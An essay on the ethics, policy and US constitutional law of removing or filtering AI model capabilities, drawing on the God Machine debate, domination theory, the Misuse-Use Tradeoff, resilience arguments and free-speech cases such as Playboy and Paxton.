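Withdrawing an AI capability resembles the God Machine in some ways. It works before anyone does harm, and it applies to everyone, although most people would never have misused the model. Users may not notice it, just as people would not notice the machine. But there are also large differences:

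| | God Machine | Scrubbed training data | Filter on a hosted model | Criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The person's decision | What the model can do | What the model returns | What happens to the person afterwards |
| Can people still decide to do wrong? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can they still do it by another route? | No | Often | Often | Yes |
| Does anyone or anything have to watch them? | Yes, their thoughts | No | Yes, their requests | Yes, enough to catch offenders |
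| Does it stop lawful acts too? | No | Some | Some | Only if people are afraid of a mistake |

Brownsword's 2019 paper distinguishes technological measures that work inside people from those that work outside them. The God Machine works inside people, and much of the discomfort it causes comes from the idea of a computer rewriting their thoughts. Removing a capability from a model works outside people. The God Machine also stops murder by any method, whereas a would-be poisoner whose chatbot can't help still has libraries, other models and perhaps training in chemistry.

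AI safeguards look worse than the machine in the last row of the table. Savulescu and Persson can stipulate that the machine never makes a mistake, but real developers have to choose how many lawful requests to block.

The line between tools and minds may also blur. Lazar (2024) notes in *Lecture I* that people now learn about the world through chatbots, which developers train to steer users away from potentially harmful requests. If someone does most of their reading and thinking with one chatbot, an idea that never comes up there may never occur to them. This would be a serious loss if the idea were a criticism of the government, but not if it were a recipe for nerve gas.

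### Living under someone else's power

Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, thinks the debate about the God Machine has paid too little attention to power. He draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who describes a slave whose kind master could stop anything the slave does but never interferes. Pettit thinks the slave is still unfree because everything the slave does depends on the master's goodwill, a condition he calls *domination*.

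The God Machine changes only the worst intentions, but the same technique could change any others. Sparrow concludes that people under the machine would be dominated even if it never made a mistake, and that they would lose their freedom altogether, not just the freedom to do wrong.

Carter's way of counting gives a different answer. If the master is certain to stay kind, the slave loses almost no freedom, because nobody is likely to block the slave's options. But few masters are that reliable, and slaves who depend on a master's mood have good reason to flatter him.

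Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine and decide borderline cases. But they would also have the machine stop the assembly from ever permitting murder or torture, or from banning certain acts that should always be allowed. This makes Sparrow's worry more serious, because somebody would have to decide what goes on both lists, and voters could never change them.

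Sparrow also doubts that governments would use such a technology well. Making people docile is probably easier than making them good, and more useful to a dictator. A country would need strong democratic institutions and well-educated citizens before it could trust its government with the technology, and Sparrow thinks such a country would probably not need it.

The methods for removing dangerous capabilities from AI models can also remove harmless ones. Researchers have used them to make models worse at medicine, virology and even Spanish. A government that can order developers to leave out the chemistry of nerve agents can use the same method to suppress the history of a massacre.

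### Companies and rules that nobody can disobey

The philosopher Seth Lazar studies *algorithmic intermediaries*, the computer systems through which people deal with one another, such as social networks, search engines and chatbots. The companies that run them can remove options instead of making rules. In its virtual world, Horizon, Meta gave each avatar a boundary that others can't cross, rather than just telling users not to grope one another's avatars. Lazar thinks most of what AI companies do to align chatbots with human values works the same way, because filters and training remove options users would otherwise have.

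Users can't disobey such a rule. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote in 1996, in a passage that Brownsword quotes, that people obey code "because one can do nothing else". Someone who thinks a law is unjust can break it openly and make their case in court, which is sometimes the right thing to do. A well-made filter removes that option, because users can't break the rule and so are never prosecuted for breaking it.

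Lazar thinks this power can be legitimate if it serves a justified end, follows proper procedures and belongs to people with the authority to use it. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 does well on the first of these tests, since repairing important software is a good reason to hold a model back. It does less well on the other two. Anthropic's decision about who should have the model affected the security of millions of people who had not chosen Anthropic to make it.

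Unlike Pettit's slave, a chatbot's users can usually leave. If they dislike one company's restrictions, they can try a rival or run an open-weight model. This limits what any one company can do to them, although it doesn't help if every company adopts the same restrictions or only one company has a model good enough for the job.

When a state orders all developers to remove a capability, users cannot get it from another developer. But voters can replace a government, and courts can strike down its orders. Pettit argues that a law does not dominate people if they have enough control over how it is made and can effectively challenge it. A strict law may therefore leave people less dominated than a mild policy that a company can change at any time.

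Leaving a capability in place can also put people in someone's power. Lazar points out that these systems give users power over one another. In the first days of 2026, almost any stranger with an X account could have Grok digitally undress a woman in a photograph posted online, and she could do very little to stop it. Women whose pictures nobody had yet altered were subject to this power too, so in Pettit's sense they were dominated by a very large number of people. A working block would have moved that power from millions of users to one company, which can at least be identified and sued.

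### Prices, accounts and penalties

A company can dominate its users without removing any capabilities. Suppose it can close any account, raise any customer's price and pass anyone's requests to the police. A journalist who depends on the model for work then has a reason not to criticize the company. Even if the company never punishes a critic, it dominates the journalist, just as Pettit's master dominates a slave he never punishes.

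A company's power over individual accounts is in one way worse than its power to remove a capability, because the company can use it against one person. It can close a critic's account without affecting anyone else, whereas removing chemistry from the training data takes the same capability away from every user.

The developer's power also depends on whether it keeps control of the model. If it removes a capability and then publishes the weights, it gives up any further power over the people who download them. If it hosts the model, it keeps that power whether it filters unsafe uses or puts a price on them.

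Prosecutors can dominate people in a similar way. If a law against misusing AI is so broad that many people break it, prosecutors can choose whom to charge, and people have a reason to avoid displeasing them. But the accused has some protection because the state must prove its case at a public trial, while a customer whose account is closed often gets only an automated email.

Domination depends less on whether a measure removes an option or raises its cost than on how much discretion its controller has and who can check that discretion. Suppose a legislature required every developer to leave the chemistry of nerve agents out of its models, listed the chemicals in the statute and let anyone affected challenge the list in court. Everyone would lose an option, but they would be less in another's power than customers of a company that can cut off any of them without giving a reason.

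## Weighing blocked good uses against irreversible harm

Publishing the list of forbidden chemicals and letting courts review it would limit the government's power over AI users, but the list could still stop a toxicologist from using AI to look for an antidote. Whether removing the capability is worth that loss depends on how much harm it prevents, how much good work it blocks, and whether people can recover if the decision turns out to be wrong.

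### What a society gains and loses when a crime becomes impossible

The obvious gain from preventing a crime is that nobody becomes a victim. Rich adds several others. The state saves the cost of investigating, prosecuting and punishing offenders. Prison alone cost almost $24,000 a year per inmate in American figures from 2008. People who would have committed the crime keep their jobs and stay with their families, and the police have no reason to stop innocent people while looking for a culprit.

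An impossibility structure also treats everyone alike. Police officers and prosecutors choose which offences to pursue, and race, politics or personal dislike can influence their choices. A car that brakes automatically at red lights does so for every driver. AI filters share this advantage only if there are no exceptions, because once a company lets approved customers past a filter, someone has to decide whom to approve.

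The most common loss is lawful conduct that gets blocked. Many crimes depend on what the offender intended, which a machine can't measure, so its designers have to block some lawful acts, let some crimes through, or both. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for the most effective ways to hack a particular network. The question could come from a criminal or from a consultant hired to find the network's weaknesses.

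Some law-breaking is also justified. A driver may speed to get an injured person to hospital, and a captain may enter a forbidden port to escape a storm. Ordinary law deals with these cases afterwards, when a prosecutor can decline to bring charges or a court can accept that the act was necessary. A device that makes the act impossible stops it whatever the reason.

Rich also worries that making a crime impossible would limit public argument about whether the law is just. Mildred and Richard Loving married in defiance of Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, and the Supreme Court struck the ban down when they challenged their convictions. If Virginia had been able to make such marriages impossible, the Lovings would have had no convictions to challenge. This is a serious objection to removing AI's ability to discuss a banned political movement. It matters much less for nerve agents, because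 few people need a test case to decide whether the ban on them is just.

Removing a capability can also weaken the penalties that back up the removal. When a crime becomes rare, the police may move officers to other work. The few people who can still commit it are likely to be the most determined, and they then face little risk of punishment. If governments came to rely on AI companies to prevent misuse and stopped training investigators to detect it, they would struggle to catch someone using an altered open-weight model.

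### The drunk-driving detector and the seat-belt interlock

Rich tests these arguments on the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, which the American government and carmakers began developing together in 2008. The system would measure alcohol in the driver's breath or through the skin, without a tube to blow into, and prevent the car from being driven if the level was over the legal limit. In 2013, Rich imagined a law requiring it in every new car.

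Drunk driving is unusually well suited to this treatment. It killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2009, it requires a vehicle, and the law defines it largely by blood alcohol concentration, which a sensor can measure. Few unsafe uses of AI can be defined by a similar measurement.

Even this detector would make mistakes. Rich recommends setting it slightly below the legal limit, which would stop some people who were entitled to drive. This reverses the old legal maxim that one wrongful conviction is worse than ten wrongful acquittals. Rich argues that being unable to start a car is much less serious than being convicted of a crime, and that people just under the limit are somewhat dangerous too. A faulty detector that strands a completely sober person on the way to a doctor is harder to excuse.

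The rarer an offence is, the more innocent people a detector stops for each guilty one. On weekend nights in 2007, 2.2% of American drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. Among 1,000 such drivers, a detector that caught all 22 drunk drivers and wrongly stopped 1% of the other 978 would stop about 10 innocent people. If only one driver in 1,000 were drunk, the same detector would stop about 10 innocent people for each drunk driver it caught. Misuse of a general chatbot is probably closer to the second case, because most requests are harmless.

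An emergency override would help a man who has been drinking and has to drive his pregnant wife to hospital. But people who have been drinking are bad judges of emergencies, and many would use it just to get home. AI companies face a similar problem when they let users explain why they need a forbidden answer, since a criminal can claim to be a doctor.

Monitoring for misuse also reduces privacy. The detector would collect information about people who drank but stayed within the law, and insurers would want that information. A filter on a hosted chatbot has to scan the requests of people who have done nothing wrong. Removing a subject from the training data avoids this problem because the company doesn't have to monitor anyone.

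In the 1970s, American regulators briefly required new cars to have an interlock that prevented people from driving without fastening a seat belt. The device failed politically. Drivers complained of "Big Brotherism", and Congress forbade the Department of Transportation from requiring it. People who don't wear a seat belt mainly endanger themselves, while drunk drivers also kill other people. Removing a model's ability to help with nerve agents is like the alcohol detector because it protects other people. A filter that stops adults from asking about the risks of drugs they intend to take is more like the seat-belt interlock.

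### A right to break the law

German constitutional lawyers have often objected that automatic enforcement makes people feel watched and so behave less freely, and that it burdens many people who have done nothing wrong. Better AI weakens both objections, because a system that is accurate enough could ignore everyone except offenders. One response in German legal scholarship is to look for a "right to violate the law", which would give courts a reason to limit such systems even if they worked perfectly.

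The phrase sounds odd, and Rich notes that American law recognises no right to commit crimes. The phrase makes most sense as a right not to be physically stopped from breaking the law, though anyone who breaks it must still accept the punishment.

If a hospital hires a security researcher to test its network and a model refuses to help, the right is no use to the researcher, who isn't breaking any law. The researcher needs a more accurate filter or a way to prove who they are.

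The right is more useful to a researcher who suspects that a company is hiding a leak of medical records and breaks into its systems to prove it, or to a journalist who wants help analysing secret government documents in a country where it is a crime to have them. Both break the law, and the public might be better off if they do.

But a refusal by one chatbot doesn't make either act impossible. The journalist can still read the documents, and the researcher can use other software. A right not to be prevented would be a weak objection to one company's refusal, but a much stronger one to a government that blocked every alternative. The right would also need limits, since nobody should have a protected opportunity to release nerve gas. Courts would have to decide which crimes were too harmful for the right to cover, so they would still have to compare the harm prevented with the good uses blocked.

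### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell offer a formula for this comparison:

*Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio.*

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of good uses. The Targetedness Ratio is, in effect, the percentage of that harm a measure prevents divided by the percentage of that value it removes. It depends on how likely the measure is to catch a misuse rather than a good use, and on how much it reduces the harm or value of the uses it catches. If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the measure prevents more harm than it removes in value from good uses.

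Suppose people use a model a million times for good purposes worth 1 unit each, and misuse it 100 times, doing 2,000 units of harm each time. The good uses are worth 1,000,000 units and the misuses do 200,000 units of harm, so the Value Ratio is 0.2. A precise removal method that stops all the misuse and 5% of the good use has a Targetedness Ratio of 100 ÷ 5 = 20 and scores 0.2 × 20 = 4. A cruder method that stops 90% of the misuse and 30% of the good use has a Targetedness Ratio of 90 ÷ 30 = 3 and scores 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

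Anderljung and Hazell's verbal definition of the Targetedness Ratio inverts their equation, dividing the percentage loss of good use by the percentage fall in harm. By that definition, the precise removal would score 0.01 and the crude one about 0.07, so the worse measure would score higher. They clearly intended the equation, since they want measures that stop misuse and leave good uses alone.

We can add a third measure, which removes nothing. The company logs requests and helps the police to find offenders, which deters 40% of the misuse and scares away 1% of the good use:

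| Measure | Misuse stopped | Good use lost | Score | Harm prevented minus good use lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise removal | 100% | 5% | 4 | 150,000 |
| Crude removal | 90% | 30% | 0.6 | −120,000 |
| Logging and penalties | 40% | 1% | 8 | 70,000 |

Logging gets the highest score, but precise removal does more than twice as much good overall. The formula is useful for rejecting measures that do more harm than good. To choose between two measures that both pass, a policymaker should compare their values in the last column.

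The averages can also hide which misusers get through. A filter that stops 90 of the 100 misusers may miss the 10 most skilled, who could be responsible for most of the harm. The policymaker therefore has to estimate the percentage of harm prevented, which may be far below the percentage of misusers stopped.

The value of good uses is just as easy to misjudge, because it includes benefits to other people. Anderljung and Hazell point out that keeping academics away from advanced models could make it harder for society to learn how those models fail. Preventing misuse can have wider benefits too. The two also cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it, which would make email much less useful.

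### When to restrict a capability

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act late in the Misuse Chain, because by then people know more about what the user did and why. They think restrictions on capabilities are more likely to be justified when later measures don't work well enough, the harm is large, and the restriction has little effect on good uses.

Their best example is a drug-discovery program called MegaSyn, which normally penalises molecules likely to be toxic. In 2021, two researchers reversed this setting to see what would happen. Running on a 2015 laptop, the program listed more than 40,000 toxins within hours, including some it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Defending every possible target from such a chemical is very hard, and punishing the attacker comes too late for the victims. A company hosting such a program could block highly toxic results and let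 antidote researchers apply for access.

Spear phishing, or sending a fraudulent message tailored to its victim, meets the conditions less well. A convincing fake email from a colleague looks much like a real one, so a model that couldn't write the fake would also be bad at writing real work emails. Email providers can filter suspicious messages, and banks can sometimes reverse a payment. Anderljung and Hazell suggest flagging users who repeatedly write suspicious messages, which leaves the ability in place for everyone else.

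Experts have tended to favour measures that leave capabilities in place. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures. The eight that stood out included outside audits, incident reports, and filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Unlearning and limits on risky functions such as web browsing were not among them. However, the experts were asked how well each measure would reduce risk if the law required it and competent regulators enforced it, but not how many good uses it would block.

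### Harm that nobody can undo

The case for removing a capability is strongest when its misuse would cause permanent harm. Courts can make a fraudster repay money, but they can't compensate people who are dead, and the attacker may also have died or have too little money to pay damages. A company that blocks too many chemistry questions can usually loosen its filter the following week, so it makes sense to risk that error more often than the irreversible one.

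In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why a state should prohibit harmful acts instead of allowing them as long as the offender compensates the victim. One of his answers is that some injuries, above all death, cannot be compensated. Another is that allowing such acts would make people afraid. If strangers could break people's arms as long as they paid compensation, everyone would worry about being next. The attacker would compensate the person whose arm was broken, but not the others who had been afraid.

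The point about fear applies well to Grok. If a man paid damages to a woman for using Grok to make a sexual picture of her, the money would not help other women who took down their photographs for fear of being next. Even full compensation for everyone pictured would not cover this harm.

Nozick's argument supports forbidding such acts, but it doesn't by itself support making them impossible, since a prohibition backed by prison is still a way of raising the cost. To justify removing the capability, we also have to show that punishment would leave too many people undeterred. For an attack that could kill thousands, even one undeterred person may be too many.

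Nozick also thought that people disadvantaged by a ban on risky conduct can deserve compensation. In his example, someone with epilepsy is forbidden to drive, although they might never have had an accident. The people the ban makes safer should compensate them for the disadvantage, for instance by helping to pay for taxis. He didn't extend this to acts such as playing Russian roulette on someone else. By the same reasoning, a terrorist has no claim to compensation for losing an AI chemistry tutor, but a pesticide researcher might. The obvious compensation would be supervised access to a model that still had the knowledge.

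Blocking good uses can also do permanent damage, which weakens the argument from irreversible harm. If a filter delays a vaccine by six months, the deaths in the meantime are as irreversible as deaths from an attack. Winter and Bullock (2026) raise a version of this objection in *Radical Optionality*. Some scholars argue that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit, because the loss would be infinite. Winter and Bullock accept the logic but doubt that it favours restriction, since powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

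This is a good reply to a plan to stop AI development altogether, but it is much less persuasive against removing one narrow ability. A model can help design vaccines without being able to give the public step-by-step instructions for spreading a virus, although developers may struggle to separate the two abilities cleanly.

### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should put most of their effort into *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage from harmful events and recover from them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they contrast this with *nonproliferation*, which tries to limit who can get powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open-weight models.

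Their practical reason is that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so some people will get around restrictions. A society that relied on restrictions would be unprepared when they failed. Their moral reason is that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Licensing AI developers restricts freedom in a way that paying for better defences doesn't.

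The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) takes its main evidence from computer security. It points out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, including criminals, but defenders used them too and knew their own systems better than attackers did, so software became safer.

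The same essay describes two attempts to restrict information or technology. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of an American bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the law that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also tried to limit the spread of strong encryption because criminals could use it. Those limits eventually ended, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Anyone applying the Misuse-Use Tradeoff to encryption in the early 1990s would have badly underestimated its good uses.

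Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition in computer security was painful and that teenagers could bring down major websites. They also accept that restricting access to the most advanced models might help for a short time. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it responds to harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who aren't responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. By this test, an emergency order against open-weight models would need a far stronger justification than a law against making sexual pictures of people without their consent.

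Their view doesn't rule out action against harms people are already suffering. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws on problems such as deepfakes.

Resilience works less well against biological weapons than against hackers. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but developing a vaccine and giving it to everyone takes much longer. Kapoor and Narayanan propose making the later steps of an attack harder, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures are sensible and would also help against attackers who never used AI. But they work by denying people something they need for an attack, so they restrict capabilities too. Anderljung and Hazell put such controls at the first stage of their chain. The disagreement about biological weapons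 is mostly over whether to block the advice or the materials.

Someone can also support resilience without thinking that AI is a normal technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects that description but suggests that the policy conclusions may be right anyway. If AI is unusually powerful, slowing down defenders but not attackers is especially dangerous.

### The price of restraint

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is more sympathetic to restriction. In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith discusses *capability restraint*, which means slowing, steering or stopping AI development as a whole. Its main purpose is to prevent humans from losing control of advanced systems, so it goes much further than removing one dangerous use. But the drawbacks Carlsmith identifies also apply, on a smaller scale, to withholding a model or a function.

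One of them is delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Suppose that safe, very advanced AI would prevent both. Then a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight we give to future generations. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a pause would easily achieve this, but later years might not.

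In this calculation, how fast the risk falls during the delay matters more than how high it was at the start. The same is true of a temporary block. A company that withholds a model for three months may prevent a great deal of harm if others use the time to repair their software. If nobody does, users lose three months of good uses and the attacks are only postponed.

Carlsmith also worries about who would gain power if AI development were restrained. A national regulator can tell AI companies to stop without building any AI itself, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them. Rival countries have no neutral authority to do this job. Inspectors would need to see each country's most valuable secrets, and the effort could leave a single project or one dominant state in control of the technology. If only democracies held back, authoritarian states could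 catch up.

Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, someone with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years if the leader stopped. Limits on hardware can slow that progress, but reliably detecting secret research into better methods would take surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. Carlsmith still wants governments to be able to impose restraint if necessary, and thinks even a few extra years could be valuable.

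### Which uncertainties decide the matter

For the worst misuses, the result depends mainly on a probability that nobody knows. The crude removal, for example, blocks 30% of good uses and scores 0.6. Suppose misuse of the model also has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does a billion units of harm, and the removal would cut this risk by 90% too. The expected harm from the disaster is 10 million units, which raises the Value Ratio from 0.2 to 10.2 and the score to 30.6. If the chance is one in 100,000, the score is only 0.63. The removal breaks even at a chance of about one in 7,500.

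Narayanan and Kapoor object to calculations like this because there are no similar past events to base the probability on, and forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. They are right that a policymaker shouldn't treat the result as a measurement. But leaving the capability in place makes sense only if the chance of disaster is low enough, so the policymaker still has to judge whether it is closer to one in 100 or one in 100,000, even without writing down a number.

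Other uncertainties are easier to reduce. A company can have chemists check a sample of blocked requests to estimate how many were legitimate. It can pay outsiders to break its safeguards and record how long they take. Governments can track how soon an open-weight model matches one that a company has withheld. If that takes six months, the removal will protect people for about six months, and its supporters should be able to say what defenders will do in that time.

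The answers will differ by use. For software flaws, defenders need the same ability as attackers, and repairs can remove the danger for good, so a short delay followed by wide release makes sense. Defences against nerve agents are poor and few members of the public need detailed help with them, so lasting removal with supervised access for researchers looks better, provided it stops people. Sexual pictures of strangers have already caused harm thousands of times, so the main uncertainty is whether a filter can recognise consent.

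How easily a government can reverse a rule also matters. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems are hard to change and that governments have been bad at predicting how technology will develop. They would rather governments spend heavily now on expertise, information and flexible legal powers, so that officials can act quickly if the danger becomes clear. For removals that can't wait, a legislature could set an expiry date for the rule and require the regulator, before any vote to renew it, to publish how many lawful requests the rule had blocked.

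## United States constitutional law: bans, burdens and prior restraint

A rule that expires unless the regulator publishes how many lawful requests it blocked might be good policy and still be unconstitutional. American judges would first ask whether the rule restricts something the Constitution protects.

There is no right to commit a crime, so someone who wants a chatbot's help making a nerve agent can't object in court when Congress removes that option, but a toxicologist who loses access to the same chemistry may be able to. Constitutional objections to removing a capability are therefore mostly about the lawful conduct that the removal also prevents, which for AI is mainly reading, writing and publishing.

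The Constitution's protection of speech also binds only governments. Rich cites the Constitution as one reason to treat government mandates differently from private precautions against crime. When xAI stopped Grok from undressing people in photographs, its users had no constitutional claim against the company. They might have had one against the government if Congress had ordered the block. Officials can't avoid this limit by privately pressuring companies, because the Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that they may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. But a regulator may threaten to enforce a valid law against unlawful pictures.

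### Burdens and bans on speech

How hard a law is to defend under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, depends on which test judges apply. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) describes three. *Strict scrutiny* applies to laws that single out protected speech because of its content. The government must show that such a law is the least restrictive way of achieving a compelling aim. *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to laws that affect speech only incidentally. Such a law must serve an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. *Rational-basis review*, which requires only a reasonable ground for the law, applies to laws against speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect, such as fraud, defamation and incitement.

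The government nearly always loses under strict scrutiny. By the Court's count, only one law had ever passed the test in a free-speech case, a ban on knowingly giving material support to foreign terrorist organisations.

A law that only makes speech more expensive or less convenient can face as strict a test as a ban. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group, Inc.* (2000). Cable companies scrambled their pornographic channels so that only subscribers could watch, but pictures and sound sometimes leaked into other homes. Congress required the companies to scramble these channels fully or show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Better scrambling was expensive, so most companies switched to the night hours. Their adult subscribers then could not watch these channels for two-thirds of the day, although 30% to 50% of adult programming was normally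 viewed before 10 p.m.

Justice Breyer, dissenting in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group, Inc.*, thought it an exaggeration to call the law a prohibition, since companies could keep broadcasting all day if they paid for better technology. The majority replied that the difference between burdening and banning speech is "but a matter of degree", and applied strict scrutiny. It struck down the law because another section of the same act let any household have a channel blocked for free, and the government could not show that this option would be ineffective if people knew about it.

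Congress raised the cable companies' costs, and as a result viewers lost the daytime programmes. Judges would have missed this main effect of the law if they had looked only at its form.

In *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) applied the same principle to information. Drug companies' salespeople used pharmacy records to see what each doctor prescribed and tailor their pitch. Vermont barred the use of these records for marketing unless the doctor agreed, but academic researchers could still get them. Salespeople could still visit doctors and say whatever they liked, but their pitches would be less effective. The Court struck down the law because Vermont had aimed the burden at particular speakers and their message.

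But a law about something else can burden speech incidentally. A ban on outdoor fires can stop a protester from burning a flag. In the same way, a tax on all the electricity that data centres use would make every chatbot answer slightly more expensive without raising much of a free-speech problem, whereas a tax only on answers about abortion would face strict scrutiny. (The Constitution does separate taxes from bans in the Export Clause, which forbids Congress to tax exports but not to prohibit them.)

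*Sorrell* also matters for training data, because Vermont had restricted what private companies could do with information in private hands. A law against training models on published virology papers would impose a similar restriction. The government could reasonably answer that it was regulating how companies build a machine, but that argument is not certain to succeed.

### Stopping speech before it happens

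American judges distinguish between preventing speech and punishing it. A *prior restraint* is an official order or licensing rule that stops speech before it happens. The idea goes back to sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England, where printers needed a licence and nobody could lawfully publish anything until a government or church censor approved it.

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota law that let courts shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance and forbid its publisher to produce another. People the newspaper had defamed could still sue. The Court said the government could block publication in rare cases, such as to stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

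Punishing speech afterwards can be much harsher than restraining it in advance and still be constitutional. Ferris Alexander sold pornography through about 13 shops. A jury found four magazines and three videotapes obscene and convicted him of racketeering. He was sentenced to six years in prison, fined $100,000, and forfeited his businesses and almost $9 million. Alexander argued that taking the businesses was a prior restraint because it also stopped him from selling lawful films. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because he could open a new shop the next day with money that didn't come from his racketeering.

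Justice Kennedy, dissenting, objected that the government could now destroy a whole book or film business over a single past offence. The majority admitted that cautious booksellers might remove doubtful but lawful material from their shelves. So the Court's distinction does not depend on how much speech a measure prevents, since a large enough penalty could prevent more speech than a narrow court order.

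One reason for the distinction is that a prior restraint restricts everyone. In 1975 the Court wrote that a free society would rather punish the few who abuse free speech than silence them and everyone else in advance. This is close to Anderljung and Hazell's argument for acting late in the Misuse Chain. The other reason is that people who break an unconstitutional law can challenge it at their trial, but people who defy a court order can usually be convicted of contempt even if the order was unconstitutional. A working filter also removes the chance to challenge a rule by breaking it, because it blocks the act itself.

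The rules about burdens and prior restraints address different dangers. A special tax on articles about nuclear power is not a prior restraint, but it faces strict scrutiny because it targets a topic. A requirement that an official approve every article before publication is a prior restraint, even though it treats all content alike.

A government-required filter doesn't fit neatly under either rule. *Alexander* defines prior restraints as orders by judges or administrators, and a law that applies to every developer is not quite such an order. But like a censor, the filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks some that no judge has found unlawful. The Court has often objected to such blocking in obscenity cases, where officials seized books or films before any judge had ruled on them.

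### The Texas age check

*Paxton* complicated the rule that burdens and bans face the same test. In 2023 Texas passed a law requiring commercial websites to check that visitors are at least 18, using government identification or transaction records, if more than a third of the websites' material is sexual and harmful to minors. Websites that don't comply can be fined up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if children access the material. Adults may still see everything once they prove their age.

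A trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. An appeals court applied rational-basis review and let it take effect. The Supreme Court chose intermediate scrutiny and upheld it by six votes to three. Justice Thomas's majority opinion argues as follows:

1. States may keep children away from material that is obscene for children, even if adults have a right to see it.
2. This power includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, and asking for proof of age is one of them, as with alcohol or tattoos.
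3. So adults have a right to see the material, but no right to see it without proving their age.
4. The burden on adults is therefore incidental, and intermediate scrutiny applies.

Justice Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the third step circular, because the majority defined the right as subject to the burden and then concluded that the burden didn't restrict it. She imagined four ways of restricting speech about the Supreme Court: banning it, taxing it at $20 a time, allowing it only on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and requiring identification to read it online. All four would face strict scrutiny, so she saw no reason to treat the Texas law differently.

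Thomas conceded in a footnote that bans and burdens face the same test when the First Amendment fully protects the speech. On his account, the difference matters only for speech that the government may restrict but not prohibit. Earlier cases had applied strict scrutiny to laws protecting children from pornography, but the majority said those laws were all outright bans, including the night-hours rule in *Playboy*. Kagan objected to that label, asking whether a park that is open from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. bans people from entering.

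Kagan is more convincing on this point. The *Playboy* majority, which Thomas joined, said that the law before it was not a complete prohibition and that this made no difference. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* also criticises the Court for applying different tests to burdens and bans.

*Paxton* may be a narrow decision, because sexual material is the only kind of speech that the Constitution protects for adults but not for children. Under *Paxton*, a state could probably require an AI company to check ages before its model writes pornographic stories. The decision would give much less support to a law requiring identification from everyone who asks a chatbot about toxic chemicals, since adults and children have the same right to read a chemistry textbook.

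### Are code, weights and answers speech?

These tests matter only if an AI model involves speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s limits on encryption, when officials treated posting an encryption program online as an export that required a licence.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but government rules required a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the program's source code, the text that programmers write and read, was speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court struck down the licence requirement as a prior restraint that gave officials too much discretion. It withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so the decision is not binding precedent.

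Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges can consider what the code makes a computer do. This reasoning supports applying intermediate scrutiny to laws aimed at a program's function.

These arguments are weaker for a model's weights. A programmer can learn how an encryption method works by reading its source code, but nobody can learn much chemistry by reading a model's weights. Researchers do exchange weights to study them, and publishing them can be part of a scientific argument, but most people download weights to run the model. A court that followed *Junger* would probably find that weights contain some speech and still give the government a good deal of room to regulate what they do.

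A chatbot's answers look much more like speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot. The companies she sued argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. A federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. The case went ahead, and the companies agreed to settle it in January 2026.

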